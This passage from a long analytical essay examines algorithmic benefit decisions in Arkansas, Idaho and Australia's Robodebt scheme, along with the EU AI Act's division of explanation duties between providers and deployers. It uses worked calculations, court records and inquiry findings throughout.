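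A ruling on procedure also left the state free to try again. The department issued an emergency rule, and the county court held the department in contempt. The state's supreme court reversed the contempt finding in April 2019, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). By then the department had adopted a new rule and the county court had lifted its ban, according to the Supreme Court of Arkansas' *Dept. of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). The replacement system was technically simpler, but it classified 30% of the people on the programme as ineligible for any care. Many lost their care before they could appeal, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by TechTonic Justice, an organisation De Liban founded.

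### Idaho's 733 records

Idaho built its own formula, which was easier to follow. It started from a fixed amount, the constant, and added or subtracted money for each answer on an assessment form. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) gives some of the figures for one plaintiff, K.C. The software took off $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation:

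$24,476.75 − $3,190.68 + $8,881.87 = $30,167.94

Other answers then moved the total up or down. Anyone with the full list of amounts could have checked the sum, but the state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret, according to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a case page by the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that sued in January 2012. The plaintiffs replied that federal law requires the method to be open to public inspection, Courthouse News reported. The court ordered the state to let the plaintiffs copy the documents behind their budgets, and the state later agreed to open its methods to the public.

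The formula showed that K.C.'s age had cost her $3,190.68, but not whether that amount was reasonable. To find out, the plaintiffs' lawyers questioned the state's analyst under oath about the data the state had used to derive the amounts.

| Stage | Records |
|---|---|
| Collected for 2009 and 2010 | 3,512 |
| Discarded as plainly erroneous | about 1,300 |
| Discarded because the Medicaid number matched nothing in the state's systems | 643 |
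| Left after the removal of other incomplete or unbelievable records | 998 |
| Usable by the statistical software | 733 |

One of the unbelievable records listed a participant's budget as $24 million. The court put the share of records discarded at 66%, which seems to leave out the first 1,300 discarded. Of all 3,512 records, 79% were discarded.

The state argued that the remaining sample of 733 was statistically significant. A sample that size can be large enough if the missing records resemble the rest, but the state's own analyst found that the area around Caldwell was substantially underrepresented, which he attributed to a change in record-keeping there. The court also inferred from the many known errors that there were others not yet found and that quality control was lacking.

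Of about 3,600 participants, a programme manager estimated that about 15% (540 people) might need more than the tool gave them, and the analyst estimated up to 10% (360 people). The state had once let staff reconsider the tool's figures, and they raised 62% of the budgets they reviewed. This suggests that the reviews, which the state later abolished, were correcting many mistakes. The 62% figure can't be applied to all budgets, since people with inadequate budgets had the most reason to ask for a review.

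The state never checked how many people received too little, and did not recalculate the formula every year, although it knew this was necessary. The lawsuit that exposed the tool's faults also delayed their repair. The programme manager testified that the state had intended to test the tool regularly but had stopped on legal advice because of the lawsuit.

### The due-process ruling

The US Constitution forbids the government to take people's property without due process, meaning a fair procedure, and benefits people already receive count as property. Courts decide what is fair by weighing the person's interest, the risk of a wrongful loss and the value of further safeguards against the government's interest, including the cost. In March 2016, the court ruled that Idaho's tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits.

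The appeals process failed the same test. Two managers could raise a budget only if a person's "health and safety" required it, but neither the legislature nor the agency had defined the phrase, and the managers did not explain their refusals. A few points on a scoring booklet could change a budget by thousands of dollars, yet participants could not use the booklet as evidence because a publisher held the copyright. Many participants needed help to appeal, and 859 participants had no legal guardian and did not live with a close relative. A manager was asked how the agency made sure such people's appeals were filed when nobody volunteered to help, and answered, "I'm not aware that we do anything."

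The court rejected the state's third draft of a notice and gave the state 90 days to produce plans for opening up the booklet, finding each appellant a suitable representative, defining "health and safety", and improving and testing the tool. It did not accept all of the plaintiffs' arguments, and refused to rule that any cut made for budget reasons would put people at serious risk of having to enter an institution.

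Idaho agreed in a settlement to finish a fair new system by 2020. It missed that date and a final deadline in 2022, according to ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025). In 2023 the court said that the state's plan to use another company's assessment while keeping the manual secret "defies logic". The court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the work, but the state was still choosing an assessment tool in September 2025.

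### The work of finding the errors

The faults were at different levels, and finding them took different kinds of evidence.

| Level | Arkansas | Idaho | What brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | An established method that looked sound | Simple addition that looked sound | Documents about the method |
| Decision system | Diabetes left out, cerebral palsy miscoded | 733 usable records out of 3,512 | The designer's recalculation in Arkansas, the analyst's testimony in Idaho |
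| Institution | No public notice of the new method | No regular testing | The published announcement in Arkansas, staff testimony in Idaho |

Most of this evidence came from discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side can demand documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath. Discovery is expensive. In the federal case in Arkansas, the judge awarded $75,780 for 378.9 hours of legal work, half of what the lawyers requested (*Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie*, U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, 2017). Jacobs had died by then, so the award went to Legal Aid on behalf of her estate. In Idaho, the court awarded $400,234 for four years of work and ruled that the state must pay for the investigation of the budget tool because the plaintiffs could not have won without it.

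The Idaho award comes to about $111 for each of the 3,600 participants, but it is 125 times what the tool deducted from K.C.'s budget for her age. Spending that much to dispute a single budget would make no sense for one person. The case was affordable because 16 people sued on behalf of everyone in the programme, with support from a civil liberties group.

Individual appeals in Arkansas rarely succeeded. By De Liban's count, nine out of 196 people won at one stage before the federal ruling, mostly Legal Aid clients with procedural arguments. People who kept their hours during an appeal and then lost owed the state the cost of the extra care. The court order of February 2017 protected only the seven plaintiffs who had sued, and everyone else had to wait another 15 months for help. In emails about the cerebral palsy error, some officials suggested that people who had not appealed had given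 up their right to object, but another argued for compensating them.

When people exercise a right to an explanation individually, each sees only their own answers and result. They can use these to catch a nurse's wrong entry, but a coding error is much easier to find by comparing many cases or rerunning the calculation. The right is therefore more useful to people who can take their explanations to a legal aid office, an auditor or an ombudsman that collects complaints. The need for such bodies may grow, as Axios reports that states are using AI for some of the additional checks that Medicaid and food assistance will require from 2027.

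### Were the nurses any easier to understand?

John Zerilli and three co-authors argued in 2019 that people apply a double standard when they expect more transparency from software than from humans, whose decisions are no more transparent. The Arkansas nurses, who had no formula, are a good test of this argument. Two nurses could have given the same person different hours without anyone finding out. The federal Medicaid agency shared this concern. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, one of its officials wrote in an email filed in court that the agency would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion".

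But a nurse with discretion could listen to an objection and add hours on the spot. After the state switched to software, De Liban says, nurses told people, "It's not me; it's the computer." One line of bad code also affected more people than a strict nurse could, reducing the hours of people with cerebral palsy across the state. Software can be rerun, however, so Fries could recalculate Jacobs's group, while nobody could have repeated a nurse's judgement in the same way. Demanding more of software is reasonable if its errors reach further and are easier to check. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022), whom Taylor cites, also argue for holding automated systems to a higher standard of transparency than people.

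Neither court needed to hold software to a higher standard than people. Arkansas would have had to announce a new rule for nurses in the same way, and the Idaho court required written criteria and reasons from two human managers as well as tests of the software.

Taylor doubts that automated systems can supply the explanations people want, and would rather judge the systems by their outcomes. The Idaho case partly supports this view, because an annual count of inadequate budgets would have revealed the problem even if no participant had understood their notice. But Idaho could also have explained its formula, which was hard to examine only because the state kept it secret.

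Judging outcomes also requires a standard of adequate care. Ledgerwood's 32 hours might have been too few, or his previous 56 too many, and counting cuts cannot show which. The version of the algorithm that ignored diabetes produced hours that New York considered acceptable. De Liban and Fries found the discrepancy by comparing the software's result with the intended method. An audit of outcomes alone could have missed it.

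### Trust and the decision to appeal

Better explanations may also make people less likely to appeal. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group was told how the AI worked, another how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (2026), a press release about the study, reports average scores on seven-point scales. Intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 with an explanation of the process and 4.33 with an explanation of the outcome. Confidence in the reliability of the process rose from 2.82 to 4.22, and emotional trust from 2.72 to 3.60.

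The researchers interpret this as trust. Explanations made people feel that the process was fair, and feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. If the rulings are sound, fewer appeals benefit everyone, including people who would have spent money on a hopeless case. In Arkansas, such people could have avoided a debt to the state by not appealing.

The same results could also mean that explanations discourage people from appealing. The study varied the explanation but not whether the ruling was right, so it cannot show whether people gave up weak appeals or strong ones. A court can treat people with respect and still decide wrongly. Suppose a reassuring letter had persuaded 100 people in Idaho not to ask for the old human review. If their cases were like those that staff reviewed, 62 of them would have missed a larger budget. An experiment could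 separate trust from discouragement by giving half the participants a ruling with a mistake in it and checking whether those with good grounds for an appeal are still willing to appeal.

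## Robodebt in Australia: a simple calculation without a lawful basis

Robodebt, an Australian debt-recovery scheme, relied on a division that anyone could do on a phone, unlike Idaho's budget formula, which was a long list of additions and subtractions that the state tried to keep secret. From 2015 to 2019, the Department of Human Services used this division to claim that hundreds of thousands of people had received too much in benefits. The law did not allow the department to prove debts this way, and government lawyers had raised doubts about the method before the scheme began.

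Much of the evidence comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry that could summon witnesses and demand documents. It heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), which reprints the commission's overview of the scheme.

### Dividing a year's income by 26

Australian benefits for people who are studying or looking for work depend on what they earn each fortnight. According to the tax policy blog Austaxpolicy, the department must reassess these payments every fortnight as income changes. Someone with no work in June can get help then, even if they earned well in January. But employers could report pay to the tax office for periods as long as a year. Robodebt compared the employer's figure with what the recipient had declared. If the two differed and the recipient did not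 explain why, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over all the fortnights in the period, a method called income averaging.

Suppose someone earns 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and claims a benefit for the other 13. They correctly declare that they earned nothing while on benefit. Averaging gives them the same income in every fortnight of the year:

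(13 × $2,000) ÷ 26 = $1,000

In simplified form, the benefit rules let people earn $150 a fortnight without losing anything, then take away 50 cents for each further dollar. The software therefore concludes that each payment was too high by

0.5 × ($1,000 − $150) = $425

Over 13 fortnights, this adds up to a debt of $5,525, although the person owes nothing. The scheme also added a 10% penalty, called a recovery fee, bringing the total to $6,077.50.

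Something very similar happened to Deanna Amato, who worked full-time for half of a financial year and then claimed a student benefit. She later told the royal commission that the averaging was "really obvious", in testimony quoted by The Conversation.

Averaging can also make a debt too small. If someone on benefits all year earns $600 every second fortnight and declares none of it, they are overpaid $225 in each of 13 fortnights, or $2,925 in total. Averaging gives them an income of $300 in all 26 fortnights and a debt of only $1,950. The method gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits have irregular work.

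The department had evidence of the problem from the start. In 2014, its analysis found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from manual calculations, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). The figure does not show how large the differences were or how many people owed nothing, but it gave the department good reason not to treat an average as proof of a debt.

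Staff had used averaging before, but only occasionally and usually when the recipient agreed that it reflected their real income. When the two sets of records did not match, an officer investigated by checking the file, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, asking the employer for details. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year this way, but in September 2016 the department began sending 20,000 letters a week.

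### Leaving recipients to disprove the debt

The first letter gave the employer's figure and asked the recipient to confirm or correct it online. Its wording implied that people had to reply, but it cited no legal power to make them. The department left out the compliance team's phone number so that people would use the website. The letter also did not warn them that the department might average the figure they confirmed. The person in the example would truthfully have confirmed that they earned $26,000 that year and then received a bill for $5,525.

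People who wanted to dispute a debt had to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier. The department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had since closed. Many people never saw the letter because it went to an old address or an online account they no longer checked. Only about 40% of recipients made contact in the 2015 pilots, so the department could have expected averaging to become the normal outcome. By 27 January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those subject to the online system.

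The debt notices did not explain the calculation. Victoria Legal Aid (2019) was still objecting to this, and reported that debts frequently fell when the department recalculated them. One sentence would have explained the calculation: "We divided your yearly income by 26 and assumed that you earned this amount every fortnight." Few people affected by automated decisions could have used a model-level explanation so easily. The person in the example would have seen the mistake at once. But they would still have needed old payslips to satisfy the department, and would not have learned that it had no legal basis to demand that they disprove an average.

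### The advice that Cabinet did not see

The Department of Human Services paid the benefits and devised the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and the law. In late 2014, a Social Services lawyer advised that a debt based on averaging "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". In January 2015, another Social Services official strongly advised against the proposal.

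In response, Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, removed the references to averaging and to the need for new legislation from a draft briefing for the social services minister, Scott Morrison. The final briefing still stated that the law would have to change, but it did not make clear that averaging was the reason. On 20 February, Morrison agreed that the two departments should work on the necessary changes.

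By 3 March, Human Services had written a proposal for Cabinet that said no legislation was required. The version that went to Cabinet's budget committee later that month did not mention averaging and said there would be "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". The committee approved it. The proposal still involved 866,857 reviews and nearly the same savings, so the royal commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved believed the department had dropped averaging.

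### From the first complaints to the Federal Court

By January 2017, the press had published many stories about wrong debts, including a report of a young man's suicide. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organisations, had already written to the minister for human services to explain why averaging produced errors. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, began an inquiry.

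Social Services gave the Ombudsman a new opinion from one of its own lawyers, which supported averaging as a last resort but cited no statute or court ruling. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 document. They claimed that Human Services had since dealt with the concerns by letting people correct the data, but the original plan had already included this. In April 2017, the Ombudsman reported that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers then cited the report against journalists, academics and a critical Senate committee.

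Recipients could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Some of its members cancelled debts because averaging alone could not prove what a person had earned. Human Services complied with those decisions but kept using averaging for everyone else. Because the tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, other recipients were unlikely to find out about them. In August 2018, outside solicitors told Social Services in a draft opinion that the law did not permit averaging, but the department did not have the opinion finalised or act on it.

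Two recipients challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, Masterton, the department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge ruled on averaging. While the second case, Amato, was under way, the Solicitor-General advised that averaged income could not prove a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady amount. The government settled with Amato in November 2019, and the court declared that averaging was not enough. The government announced that it would stop raising debts from averaged income alone.

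### Refunds, settlements and individual blame

According to the Australian Government's response to the royal commission, the department carried out 220,439 reviews before 2017, 681,292 under a second version of the scheme and 247,459 under a third. About 81% of the reviews therefore came after the scheme's faults were public.

In 2020, the government agreed to refund $746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of roughly $1,960 each, and to cancel debts totalling $1.751 billion. Not everyone affected had paid a debt, and the *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. The government also settled a class action that year for $112 million.

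In 2025, the government agreed to pay a further $475 million. A court approved this settlement, the largest in an Australian class action, in June 2026, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). SBS News puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. The original package of measures, of which Robodebt was the main part, was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years.

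About 125,000 people are due to receive compensation free of tax and income tests (AAP, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*). Without the exemption, compensation for a false debt could have reduced someone's current benefit. Parliament passed the necessary law in September 2026 (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*). The company that funded the class action has gone to the appeals court over the payout (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*).

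The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first decided to take no action. The NACC reconsidered after its inspector found that the NACC's head had mishandled a conflict of interest. The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officials while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared, and that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It classed both acts as serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four people of corruption, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, the former head of Human Services. The NACC referred nobody to prosecutors, because key admissions made during its investigation were inadmissible in a criminal trial.

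### Changes to the law

The royal commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. Under it, people would have a clear way to seek a review, departments would explain on their websites how the automated process works, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. The commission also recommended that the government consider setting up a body to monitor and audit such systems. To address failures inside government, it recommended that cabinet proposals state whether they need new legislation and include any legal advice on the question, that officials have a statutory duty to help the Ombudsman, and that the tribunal publish important social security decisions.

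The Australian Government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported that accepting the two on automated decisions committed the government only to considering a framework and an audit body. The government funded work on a framework and the return of the Administrative Review Council, an advisory body, according to the Department of Social Services' *Government response to Robodebt Royal Commission*. Parliament brought the council back in a 2024 act that also replaced the tribunal, and the Attorney-General's Department began a consultation on the framework late that year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has since implemented the recommendations on budget proposals and dealing with the Ombudsman.

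A more limited duty is due to start on 10 December 2026 under a 2024 amendment to the Privacy Act. Government agencies and companies covered by the act will have to disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of decisions they make with computer programs and what kinds of personal information the programs use. The duty applies to decisions that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. It also covers programs that contribute substantially to a person's decision, so an organisation cannot avoid it by adding a human approval step. The policy does not have to describe the calculation, so Human Services could have complied by writing that it used tax office data in automated decisions about overpayments, without mentioning averaging.

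In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Terry Carney argues that the wider reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such schemes. Carney is a former tribunal member whose criticism of averaging helped prompt the 2018 legal opinion.

### A duty to justify the system

Better letters would have helped people dispute their debts, but Gillis and Simons (2019) argue in *Explanation < Justification* that an institution's main duty should be to justify its system as a whole. They compare explaining a model to describing the physics of a car crash. If a wheel comes off a month after Ford serviced your car, a description of the forces on the wheel may be true, but you want to know why the service did not prevent the accident. They argue that institutions should likewise have to defend their choices in designing and using a system,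 mainly to regulators with enough information, resources and power.

They prefer regulators to individuals partly because, as in Arkansas and Idaho, faults can be easier to find by comparing many cases and too expensive for one person to pursue. They add that explanations can distract people from the choices behind a system. If Facebook showed users how living in another state would change their news feed, users might stop asking why Facebook ranks posts by engagement.

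Gillis and Simons list questions that an institution should have to answer with reasons. The table below adapts them to Robodebt and adds a final question of a different kind.

| Question | An honest answer in 2015 |
|---|---|
| What is the goal? | To recover overpayments and save money |
| What is the system meant to find out? | Whether someone received too much in a particular fortnight |
| What data does it use? | Employers' totals for periods of up to a year |
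| What does it leave out? | How much the person earned in each fortnight |
| What do staff do? | As little as possible, because the savings depend on it |
| Which law permits it? | Social Services' lawyers doubt that any does |

Their list, written with private companies and machine learning in mind, does not include the last question. A company can usually choose how to make its decisions unless a law forbids it, but a benefits agency needs legal authority to demand money, so this question should have come first for Robodebt.

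In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk wants government officials to answer to the public. They would give what Pamuk calls a system-level justification, explaining in ordinary language why they set up a system, what they designed it to achieve, how well it does this, and who gains and loses. Citizens would judge the answers by political standards such as fairness, as they judge a new budget or a change to benefits.

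Pamuk objects to counterfactual explanations because they help people get what they want by making them do what the state suggests. Parents who learn that they could keep their child by moving house or getting treatment have little choice but to obey, even if they cannot see why doing so would help. Such explanations also present the outcome as the result of a person's own shortcomings. In Robodebt, for example, the department could have told a recipient, "If you had sent us your payslips, you would not owe anything." That could be true and useful, but it would take for granted that recipients must disprove a debt that the department has not proved.

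Other counterfactuals would have been more revealing. The person in the example would have owed nothing if they had earned $3,900 that year instead of $26,000, because their average would have been $150 a fortnight. Earning more before claiming a benefit should not create a debt, so this counterfactual would have exposed the fault in the method. But the department, like a lender, would have chosen which counterfactual to send.

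Pamuk's best evidence for public justification is the case of British school grades in 2020. The government had cancelled exams because of the pandemic, and an algorithm assigned grades based on each school's past results, teachers' rankings of their students and earlier exam results. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. A counterfactual explanation could only have shown students that they needed a higher ranking. Pamuk argues that people could connect the unfair results to particular choices because the government had stated its reasons, which were to limit grade inflation and keep the distribution close to that of past years. Protests followed, and two senior officials resigned.

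The case does not show that the justification made the difference. Students received their grades on the same day and could compare them, so they might have protested whatever reasons the government gave. Robodebt letters reached people over several years, and most recipients had no easy way to compare them.

### Would a published justification have stopped Robodebt?

There are good reasons to think it would. The arithmetic was simple enough for welfare groups and journalists to check. The royal commission believed a bill to authorise averaging would certainly have met opposition in parliament and from the public. A document that included the 2014 legal advice and the 95% figure would have been very hard to defend.

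But the officials who drafted the Cabinet proposal could also have written the public justification and repeated the sentence about "no change". Publication might only have spread the false account more widely. Giving the justification to a regulator, as Gillis and Simons recommend, would not necessarily have helped either. The Ombudsman asked about the legal basis, received a misleading answer and published a reassuring report. Gillis and Simons quote a warning that accountability institutions can "create veils of legitimacy that mask abuses", but set the problem aside as a separate one. It was central to Robodebt because ministers relied on the Ombudsman's report to defend the scheme.

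Public knowledge of averaging was not enough to stop the scheme. After the scandal of January 2017, ministers said they were recovering taxpayers' money from people who did not deserve it, and the department went on to carry out more than 900,000 reviews. Pamuk accepts that public justification works only with a critical audience and effective ways to punish officials. Another problem with relying on political standards is that a majority may be content with a scheme that treats an unpopular minority unfairly. The royal commission found that welfare fraud was minuscule but that politicians had given the public a different impression.

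A legal standard protects people even when they are unpopular. Pamuk agrees that checking a system against existing law is appropriate when the system only applies that law to individual cases, as Robodebt was supposed to do. After Cabinet, the Ombudsman and the tribunal had all failed to stop the scheme, two individuals forced the government to obtain proper advice and accept a court's declaration. Regulators may be better than individuals at finding patterns, but people also need a way to reach a court when regulators fail.

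A published justification would probably have stopped Robodebt if it had included the original legal advice and test results, and if someone outside the two departments could have checked them before the first letters went out. But officials who expect legal advice to be published may avoid asking difficult questions in writing, or may leave unwelcome advice in draft, as Social Services did in 2018. The royal commission recommended that departments finalise draft advice within three months or record why they had not.

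The commission also wanted Cabinet ministers to see legal advice on new proposals, but this would not let the public check what a department had told ministers. Its one unnumbered recommendation was to repeal the freedom of information exemption for Cabinet documents. That was not among the 56 recommendations the government accepted.

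## The EU AI Act: explanation duties split between provider and deployer

When an employer rejects job applicants using bought-in software, the people who understand the model usually work for another company, unlike in Robodebt, where the officials who devised the calculation and the lawyers who doubted its legality worked for the same government. The EU's AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, therefore divides explanation duties between a system's provider and its deployer. The provider is the firm that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The deployer is the firm or public body that uses it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes both definitions.

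The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Some of these are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices. Annex III of the Act lists the others by use, including credit scoring and recruitment. In July 2026, legislators postponed most of the duties for Annex III systems until 2 December 2027.

### From the software company to the rejected applicant

Suppose a software company sells a tool that scores CVs from 0 to 100. A logistics firm uses it to hire a warehouse supervisor, and 400 people apply. The firm's recruiter opens only applications that score 70 or more. One applicant, who spent 14 months out of work caring for a parent, loses 12 points for the gap, scores 64 and receives a standard rejection.

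The provider has to write technical documentation before it sells the tool (Article 11). Annex IV lists the contents, which include the system's general logic, what the developers designed it to optimise, their main choices and reasons, the training data and the test results. This is mainly a model-level explanation, but it should also reveal why the company counts gaps against people. Regulators can demand to see the documentation, but the applicant can't, and the employer can only if its contract allows it. It's possible that no outsider will ever read it, because makers of recruitment tools check their own compliance. Among Annex III systems, only biometric ones may need an outside body's assessment before sale.

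The employer receives instructions for use instead (Article 13). These cover the tool's purpose, accuracy and known risks. "Where applicable", they also include information that helps the employer interpret and explain a score. Article 13 also requires the provider to design the tool so that deployers can interpret its output. That requirement counts against a provider who argues that it has nothing applicable to include because its tool cannot give reasons for individual scores.

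The provider and the employer share the duty of human oversight. The provider has to build the tool so that a person can understand a score and disregard it (Article 14), and the employer has to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority (Article 26). The recruiter in the example may have both, but someone who opens only the applications that score 70 or more can overrule the software's favourable scores but not its unfavourable ones.

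Article 26 also requires the employer to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them, but does not expressly require the employer to name the product.

The fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) comes closest to an institutional explanation. In it, the deployer describes how and how often it will use the system, whom the system could harm, who will oversee it and how people can complain. The logistics firm doesn't have to write one, though a public hospital using the same tool would, because the duty covers only public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance.

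Finally, the provider has to register the tool in a public EU database (Article 49), with a short description of its inputs and logic and a copy of the instructions for use. Public authorities that use the tool also have to register their use and summarise their impact assessment. Private employers do not have to register, so the applicant could look up the tool in the database but not see which private employers use it.

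| Duty | Who owes it | Main level | Who can read the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Provider | Model | Regulators |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Provider | Model and decision system | Deployer, and the public through the database |
| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Provider designs it, deployer staffs it | Decision system | Regulators, from both firms' records |
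| Notice (Article 26) | Deployer | Decision system | Applicant |
| Impact assessment (Article 27) | Mainly public-sector deployers | Institution | Regulator, with a public summary from public authorities |
| Registration (Article 49) | Provider and public authorities | Institution, with an outline of the model | The public |
| Explanation on request (Article 86) | Deployer | Decision system | Applicant |

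National equality bodies may also need the documents, for example to investigate whether the tool puts carers at a disadvantage. Under the amended Article 77, they request the documents from the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. If necessary, the authority must obtain them from the provider or deployer. Equality bodies can still approach companies directly where other laws give them that power.

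### The role of the software and the main elements of the decision

Under Article 86, the applicant can ask the employer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*, the European Commission's online copy).

In the example, the software's role was to exclude the applicant before anyone read the CV. The main elements of the decision were the cut-off of 70 and the 12 points deducted for a gap in employment. Without that deduction, the applicant would have scored 76. The employer could explain this by writing, "The software scored your CV 64. Our recruiter opens only those that score 70 or more, so nobody read yours. The software deducted 12 points for a 14-month gap in employment." A reply such as "We use AI to support our recruiters, and other candidates were a closer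 match" might be true, but it would explain neither the software's role nor the main elements of the decision.

The better answer is a system-level explanation. Its last sentence could come from a feature attribution, but only the employer knows what the recruiter does with the scores. Article 86 does not clearly require the employer to explain why it penalises gaps or why it bought this tool.

The right covers decisions made "on the basis of" the software's output, whether or not a person makes the final choice. An employer therefore cannot avoid it by adding a human approval step, as Uber tried to do under the GDPR. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the affected person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

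The right to an explanation under Article 86 has three exclusions. According to Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act*, it does not cover AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure, such as road traffic or the water supply. EU or national law can make other exceptions. Article 86 also applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the same right. In the example, the software alone excluded the applicant, so the GDPR probably already entitles them to an explanation. If the recruiter had read all 400 CVs and given the scores only modest weight, the GDPR might not apply, and Article 86 would be more useful. An article published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the right may have limited practical effect because it is secondary to the GDPR and covers only high-risk systems.

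BEUC, the European consumer federation that campaigned for Article 86, insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium) says in its *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. But Article 86 sets no deadline for a reply and does not oblige the employer to reconsider. The applicant can complain to the market surveillance authority about a breach of the Act, but would need another law to challenge the rejection itself. They could argue, for instance, that penalising gaps in employment discriminates against women, who take more time off to care for relatives.

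### The employer owes what the provider knows

The less an employer's staff contribute to a decision, the more the employer depends on the provider to explain it. If a recruiter reads every CV and writes down reasons, the employer can explain its decisions with little help. But if the software rejects people by itself, a main element of the decision is the 12-point penalty, which the employer can learn about only from the provider.

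Article 86 binds only the deployer. The provider mainly contributes what Article 13 makes it build into the tool and its instructions, so an employer that wants reasons for individual scores should ask for them in the purchase contract. The contract could require the tool to store the points each applicant gained and lost, and let the employer share them with the applicant. It should also cover old versions of the model, because rerunning an old application on an updated model could produce a different score for different reasons. The employer has to keep the tool's logs for at least six months, but Article 86 sets no time limit for requests. A small employer may be less able than a large one to negotiate these terms, and may have to accept the provider's standard contract.

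A third company is involved if the provider built its tool on a general-purpose language model. Article 25 requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The 2026 amendments added AI models to the supplies this covers. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. Companies that make general-purpose models already have to give firms that build on them documentation about what the models can and cannot do. That documentation describes the model in general, so it would not explain why one CV lost 12 points.

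Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, shares Babic and Cohen's doubts about after-the-fact explanations, especially for models as complex as these. Douglas would therefore allow full automation only with interpretable models, and never to predict how people will behave. A provider could partly meet this condition by using the language model only to extract dates and qualifications from CVs, and scoring them with a simple formula. The 12 points would then be exact, and the applicant could check whether the model had read the dates correctly.

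An employer might also use a general chatbot, rather than a specialist tool, to rank CVs. Mills (2026) points out in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that deployers who put someone else's system to a high-risk use take on the provider's duties. The employer would then have to produce technical documentation for a model it did not help build. Under the amended Article 25, the chatbot's maker would have to hand over documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. Failing to do so can now lead to a fine. However, a maker does not have to give this help if it has clearly specified, for example in its terms of service, that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The employer could then have to meet the provider's duties without the information it needs.

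### Which explanation method fits which duty

The Act does not prescribe any technical method of explanation. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (April 2026), Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul tried to work out which methods suit which duties. They started with 30 surveys covering more than 100 methods, focused on the most widely cited, and selected ten methods that work with any kind of model.

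The researchers rated each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties. They started with ratings suggested by ChatGPT and changed all of them after reviewing the literature. One of the three researchers, a legal expert, worked out which properties each article requires. They read Article 86 as requiring explanations that are faithful to the model, robust and short. A faithful explanation names the factors that mattered and no others. Robustness mainly means that similar cases get similar explanations, while resistance to manipulation counts at half weight. They also excluded methods that give the wrong kind of explanation, such as those that describe only a model's average behaviour when the article requires an explanation of one case.

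The overall score is the average of the three qualities, each on a scale up to 1. For SHAP, the attribution method based on Shapley values, the result for Article 86 is

(1.0 + 0.8 + 0.6) ÷ 3 = 0.80

SHAP ranked first for Article 86, for the instructions and oversight duties (0.84), and for technical documentation (0.76). Anchors, which looks for a short if-then rule that nearly always produces the same output, ranked second for Article 86. RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP to extract rules from a model, ranked third, although in the published ratings it ties with DiCE, which generates counterfactuals.

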